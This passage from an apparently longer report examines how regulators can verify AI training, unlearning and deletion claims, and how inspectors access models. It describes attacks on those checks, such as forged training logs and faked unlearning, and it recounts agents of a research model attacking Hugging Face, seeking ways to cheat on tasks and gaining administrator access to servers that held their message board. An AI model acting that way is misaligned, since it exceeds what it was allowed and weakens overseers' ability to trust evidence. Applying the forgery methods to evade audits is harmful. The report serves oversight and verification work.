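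Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They tried many random batches of 1,000 images, kept the closest match, and got within about 0.000001 of the original step. They concluded that neither the final weights nor a log of intermediate weights can prove that a developer removed training data from a model. The developer can only show that it followed a deletion procedure that outsiders can audit.

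### How well forged logs hold up

An inspector can rerun a logged step and compare the result with the log. Even an honest log differs slightly from the rerun, because of the rounding differences that affect replayed transcripts, so a forgery succeeds only if its error is small enough to pass for rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forgery errors with rounding errors, which Thudi and colleagues had not done, and found that known forgeries were usually easy to detect. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error in two of the three number formats tested.

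The results were less reassuring for bfloat16, a compact number format that developers often use for large models. Rounding errors were much bigger, and the errors from forging whole batches were only about 100 times larger than them. When the forger had to replace one example in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no bigger than rounding error. But a forger has to replace the example every time it appears in training, and the error varied widely from one point in training to another. The largest model tested had 5.7 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for leading models.

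In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove, under certain assumptions, that the data points that could stand in for a given one are a tiny share of all possible data, and that this share shrinks as the inspector's tolerance tightens. So a forger would probably need to construct unusual data, which statistical tests might reveal. The tolerance is still crucial. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes forged logs that reliably pass at a tolerance of 0.001.

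Asking a model questions is a poor way to check a claim that it has unlearned something. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model's answers look as if unlearning has happened while leaving its internal state unchanged. The attack fooled answer-based checks about 97% of the time, but a check that compared the model's activations before and after the supposed unlearning rejected more than 99% of the fakes. An inspector checking an unlearning claim should therefore ask for access to the internals of both the old and new versions. Passing the activation check is only evidence that something changed inside the model, though, and a developer that knew about the check might learn to imitate the change.

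### Proof-of-learning

A training record is much better evidence of how a model was trained than the final weights are. It contains the training data and the order in which the developer used it, the code, settings and random seeds, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). With all of these, an inspector can rerun part of the training and see whether it leads from one checkpoint to the next.

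Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps. It also logs the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a fingerprint of those examples.
2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the inspector can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. It can keep the data private until the inspector asks for it, and the fingerprints prevent it from substituting other data.
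3. The inspector checks the starting weights. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the claimed distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.
4. For each pass through the data, the inspector finds the segments in which the weights moved furthest and reruns them.
5. The inspector measures the distance between each rerun's final weights and the recorded checkpoint, and rejects the record if any distance exceeds a set tolerance.

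Rerunning the training steps with the biggest changes makes sense because a fabricated record often contains a sudden jump. But Jia and colleagues designed the procedure mainly for disputes over stolen models, in which the cheat has only the final weights and wants to fake a record with less computation than training would take. In a compliance case, the developer is the suspect and can edit the complete genuine record. Researchers later found that the original procedure accepted some false records even in the setting it was designed for.

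### Linking the seed to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the method to handle dishonest developers. Their main addition is a random seed that depends on the data. The developer computes a fingerprint of every training example, combines the fingerprints with a short random number of its own, and computes a fingerprint of the result. This final fingerprint is the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

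If the developer later removes Ann's record from the list, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the order of all the other data. The saved checkpoints would then not match the new order. This makes it very hard to swap in another dataset after training, even one that differs by a single example. It is also hard to design data in advance to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on each example.

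The inspector then tests every segment cheaply. Models do slightly better on data they have just trained on than on similar data they have never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as:

memorisation = average error on unseen data − error on the listed example

In an honest record, the model's memorisation of a segment's data jumps at the first checkpoint after that segment. The inspector can look for the jump using only 1% of the data. Computing the fingerprints and running this test take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

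Rerunning a segment takes more compute, so the inspector reruns only suspicious segments and a random selection of others. The rerun's error is the distance between its final weights and the recorded checkpoint, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved ten units and the rerun finished 0.1 units from the checkpoint, the error is 1%.

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of false record on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters:

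| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the data used earlier in the second | A sudden jump in the weights, and no lasting memorisation of data from before the join |
| Smooths over the jump with invented checkpoints | No memorisation of the data listed for those checkpoints |
| Lists data the developer never used | Too few of the listed examples show the expected jump in memorisation |
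| Leaves out extra data the developer did use | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by a rerun |

Extra data is the hardest to catch, because the inspector can't test for memorisation of undisclosed examples. Reruns did detect a segment to which the researchers had added 5% of computer code. But Choi and colleagues warn that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. So the inspector would probably catch a developer that trained on Ann's record and then deleted it from the list, but probably not one that trained on it without ever listing it.

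The developer also has to know all the data and fix the seed before training starts. That rules out reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data during training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this method could cover only part of a leading model's training.

### How many segments to rerun

Suppose 1% of the segments in a record are false and a rerun always exposes a false one. By the same reasoning as for sampling transcripts, the chance of catching at least one in 299 random reruns is:

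1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95%

If the record has 10,000 segments, 299 reruns take about 3% as much computation as the original training. If it has 1,000, the inspector needs about 260 reruns, which take about 26% as much. More frequent checkpoints therefore reduce the computation needed for inspection but take up more storage. For a model of 1,000 gigabytes, 10,000 checkpoints would fill ten million gigabytes.

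Random reruns are a good way to check claims about the bulk of the training data, but a poor way to find one short episode. If a single segment out of 10,000 were false, 299 reruns would have only a 3% chance of finding it, and a few harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training. An inspector worried about this should rerun all of the last stages of fine-tuning where possible, since they are usually much shorter than the rest of training.

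### Differences between machines

The 95% figure assumes exact reruns. Suliman and colleagues got identical results when they used the same type of chip and software and switched off a feature that picks the fastest method for each calculation. With the feature on, reruns of one small model differed by about 0.00000001 on the same type of chip. On a different type, they differed by up to 0.000001 in one test. An inspector who set the tolerance using only their own chips could therefore reject an honest developer that had used a different type.

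A looser tolerance lets more false segments pass. If only half of them produced errors above the tolerance, the inspector would need 598 reruns to have a 95% chance of catching one. If none did, reruns would never catch one. Longer segments make this problem worse because small differences in each step's result carry into the next.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs vary between chips. They compare gradients, because the later calculations that turn gradients into weight changes can hide a deviation. The company doing the training commits to its record before anyone selects the segments to rerun. Their method caught every false record in their tests, including some made by an attacker who knew the tolerance. Under the same kind of attack, each of three earlier schemes, including proof-of-learning, accepted false records in at least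 one test. Saving evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000, and verification added 14.3% to the computation.

The method isn't meant to catch deviations within the tolerance. It also raises false alarms, at a rate of less than 0.5% when the training set-up stayed the same. If that rate were 0.5% for each rerun, 299 reruns of an honest record would have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After a failed rerun, the inspector should therefore examine that segment more closely, ideally on the original type of chip, before accusing anyone.

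### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could replace reruns and keep the weights and data secret. The developer commits to its data and weights, then proves mathematically that each training step followed from the one before. This is harder than proving that a model produced a given answer, because training involves many more calculations and every step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system called Kaizen that needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10.1 million parameters.

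By 2025, researchers could prove fine-tuning steps for much larger models if they trained only a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the system in *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with three billion to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a final proof for the whole run that an inspector can check on a laptop in less than 0.2 seconds.

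Proving the main training run of a leading model is not yet feasible. If the slowdown were also 1,000 times, a run that took a month would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware. Liang and colleagues' "proof of training" instead shows how well a committed model performs on text that the inspector chooses afterwards. They estimate that the main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof is useful evidence for a claim about behaviour, but it contains no information about how the developer trained the model.

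### What a valid record leaves open

Even a perfect record shows only that a particular run could have produced the weights. Chou and colleagues make this point about proofs of training in general. It matters for compliance because other data or runs may also have contributed.

The developer might have started from a model it had already trained on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, describes a company that trains first on data it has scraped privately and then on the trust's data. Checking that the starting weights were random would expose this. If the developer openly started from an existing model, the inspector needs that model's training record too, and so on back to a model that started from random weights.

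Forbidden material can also influence a model indirectly. Suppose a developer trains one model on pirated textbooks, has it write a million practice questions, and trains a second model on those. The second model's training record could be complete and accurate, pass every rerun, and include no pirated book. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't reveal this either, because it can show that the developer used the committed data but not where the data came from. Someone still has to examine the data and ask who or what produced it.

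A record of one training run also doesn't reveal the others. Choi and colleagues deliberately let developers try several seeds, so a developer could still select among finished models unless it had to register its runs in advance. A record can establish how much computation the final run used, but a rule that also counted failed runs or the production of artificial data would require evidence of those too. An inspector could compare the total with the data centre's usage logs and ask the developer to explain any large difference.

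The EU's public summary of training content is meant for copyright holders, so it has to be short enough for them to read. An inspector can't rerun training from it or use it to show that a dataset was left out. A training record could expose a seriously false summary, but most of the record would have to stay confidential, so an author deciding whether to make a copyright claim would never see it.

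## Copies, secrecy and where inspection takes place

Weights, transcripts and training records are computer files, so anyone who has them can copy them perfectly. Each copy a developer gives a regulator is another that someone could steal. Because a copy carries no trace of other copies, inspecting or deleting one doesn't show whether others exist.

### The risk of theft

Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing a model's weights from its developer, and a 5% chance of stealing them from a regulator with weaker security. If both hold a copy and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

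1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%

The figures are invented, but they show that the holder with the weakest security accounts for most of the risk. A theft may go unnoticed, since the owner still has the file. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and the thief can run it without the developer's filters, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on to others.

Identical copies also make a leak hard to trace. To tell which copy leaked, a developer could make a tiny, harmless change to each one. But the regulator's copy would then have a different fingerprint from the model in use, and the inspector would lose the simplest way to check that they had the right weights.

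### Claims that a model was deleted or quarantined

An inspector can watch a developer erase a model from a server, but a copy may remain in a backup, in another data centre or with a cloud company. The inspector could search the developer's storage for files with the model's fingerprint, but the search would miss compressed or encrypted copies, and the inspector can't search storage they don't know about.

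Records made before the deletion are more useful. If the developer logged every copy and transfer from the end of training onwards, the inspector can check what happened to each copy. A senior manager could also sign a statement that no other copies exist. The statement wouldn't prove deletion, but it would give the manager a strong personal reason not to lie.

Encryption makes deletion easier to check. If the developer stored the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key would make every copy useless. The inspector would still have to find out whether anyone had copied the key or saved an unencrypted version while the model was running.

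A developer that quarantines a model keeps the weights but stops people from using them. The inspector can examine the access logs for the stored copy and hold one of the two keys needed to open it. Neither measure would reveal a second copy elsewhere.

### Five ways to inspect a model

An inspector can avoid taking a copy by working on the developer's premises or servers. Secure hardware or a sealed deposit can restrict what both sides do. Delivery to a government facility gives the inspector the most control. If the weights leak under any of these arrangements, the developer loses its property and the public faces whatever danger the model poses.

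| Arrangement | Who can watch, alter or interrupt the inspection | Who has to keep the weights safe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The developer, through its control of the building, computers and accounts | The developer, which must also guard against the inspector |
| Remote access to the developer's servers | The developer, and anyone who steals the inspector's login | The developer, with the inspector responsible for protecting the login |
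| Secure hardware | Whoever hosts it can switch it off, but should not be able to watch or secretly alter the work | The host, relying on the chip manufacturer |
| Sealed deposit with a third party | The third party can delay or refuse to open it; afterwards, whoever runs the computers has control | The third party, as well as the developer |
| Government facility | The government | The government, as well as the developer |

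Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer inspection on the developer's premises because it gives full control over access to the weights and training data. But they consider it infeasible as a general system, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

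Inspectors who visit a developer still depend on its systems, so the developer can obstruct an inspection without meaning to. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, and its filters also interfered with their work until OpenAI switched off the ones for hacking.

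Remote access can allow nearly as thorough an inspection as having a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an inspector can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. The risks they list range from an evaluator carelessly storing a password to a government stealing the weights through unknown software flaws. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities can help someone work out details of a model's architecture.

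One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the server. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in a little over two hours. At one megabit a second, it would take about 93 days, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. The slower connection is fast enough for reading text but too slow for studying activations. If one layer produces 16,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, the connection could carry that layer's activations for only about four tokens a second. The inspector would have to run the analysis next to the model and take away only the results.

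Tlaie and Farrell also recommend tamper-proof logs of who used the model and which calculations they ran. These logs help catch a thief, but the developer could learn from them what the inspector was testing, which is why the EU can require logging to be switched off. A neutral party could keep the log instead and open it only if someone suspected a theft.

Secure hardware reduces the need for trust on both sides, because attestation can show which weights and test program the hardware has loaded. Tlaie and Farrell thought secure hardware was the most promising way to keep a model private during a remote inspection, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Cai and colleagues' test on a model with eight billion parameters suggests that it can, although leading models are far larger.

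A sealed deposit is better for preserving evidence than for testing a model. The developer would give an encrypted copy of the model to a third party, give the regulator the copy's fingerprint, and agree on the conditions for opening it. The developer could split the key among itself, the regulator and the third party so that any two could open the copy. The inspector should run the model once before the copy is sealed, because a developer could otherwise deposit the wrong file or leave out the code needed to run the model.

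Delivering the weights to a government facility is the best way to keep tests secret from the developer. But a facility that held several companies' weights would be an exceptionally attractive target, and developers might worry that the government would use their models for other purposes.

The EU had not explained how it would manage these risks when OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had not decided which of its bodies would receive access. Asked about safeguards, the Commission's spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions. Under the August regulation, the Commission decides the means of access case by case.

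### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors work on their premises, on terms that differ a good deal.

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds model architecture by default because METR's assessors may also work for other companies. The team also has to keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

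According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the missing material. Other assessors have fewer rights under a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

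OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including samples of its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The lab can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

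OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to the terms thezvi reproduced, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

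Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This could deter an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly. Tlaie and Farrell support confidentiality agreements for evaluators, but say these should not weaken whistleblower protections.

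Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

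Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their assessors and negotiated the terms. As recently as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Within days, Anthropic had become more flexible. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One proposal under discussion was for company employees to watch the assessors work.

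Money may also affect independence. The assessors will come from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Embedded assessors can get much better evidence than outsiders who only query a model, and they can ask follow-up questions. But the developer has to agree to the investigation. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which is one of the first things a regulator might want to know. A regulator with legal powers can decide to check this itself, though it may have less experience with such investigations.

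### The ChatGPT logs

Complete records can expose people who have nothing to do with an investigation. This was the main issue in a dispute over ChatGPT conversations in a New York copyright case. News organisations suing OpenAI wanted the conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work and how people used it.

The news organisations originally asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared to involve the plaintiffs' work. It argued that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant and that disclosing it would invade users' privacy.

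In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations without the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She also found that users had enough protection because the sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see it.

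District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He rejected the argument that a court must choose the least intrusive way of obtaining evidence. He also distinguished ChatGPT users, who had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, from people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. The order for OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations remained in force, and the copyright claims were still undecided.

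Under OpenAI's narrower offer, the plaintiffs would have received only the conversations that OpenAI's own search found. If 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, about 2,000 would be relevant. A search that missed half of them would have given the plaintiffs 1,000, with no way to find the others. An inspector checking how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice would have the same problem if the developer chose the search terms.

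De-identification doesn't remove all the risk, because a combination of details, such as a rare illness, a small town and a job, can identify someone. If the software left identifying details in one conversation out of 1,000, the sample would expose 20,000 conversations. A regulator that needed only a failure rate could have inspectors search the full sample on an isolated computer and take away just the counts and a few carefully checked examples.

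### The model investigators could not query

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts but could not query the model. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

The investigators therefore couldn't replay the transcripts with changes to see how the model would behave, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. They asked, among other things, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the attack. Many of the tasks were impossible, so an obvious experiment would have been to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

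Other evidence was less reliable because OpenAI captured it late. The company copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. A copy made on 13 July, with its fingerprint stored elsewhere, would have largely settled the question.

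The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them within the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

A preservation duty would require a developer, after a serious incident, to save the logs and a working copy of the whole system, and to lodge digital fingerprints of both with someone outside the company. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need continuing access to the same model, even after the developer replaces it, so that they can repeat earlier tests.

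Preserving evidence can conflict with containment. A company whose agents are attacking other systems has to stop them quickly, and shutting down servers or resetting containers can destroy logs. If the company keeps the model, someone could steal it or run it again. Deleting it would reduce those risks, but investigators could no longer test it and could not reliably confirm that every copy was gone.

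An encrypted copy kept offline is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's statement implies that it kept the research model's weights, so investigators may still be able to test them. They could use an isolated computer, with simulated websites in place of the internet and a second organisation holding one of the keys. The developer could also continuously copy the most important logs to separate storage, so that staff could shut down the affected servers without losing those logs.

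Preservation can conflict with privacy too. In May 2025, earlier in the copyright case, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, even those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI no longer had to save new conversations after that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved under the order. A preservation duty for AI incidents would need similar limits, with a defined set of records and a date on which the regulator must either renew the duty or let the developer delete them.
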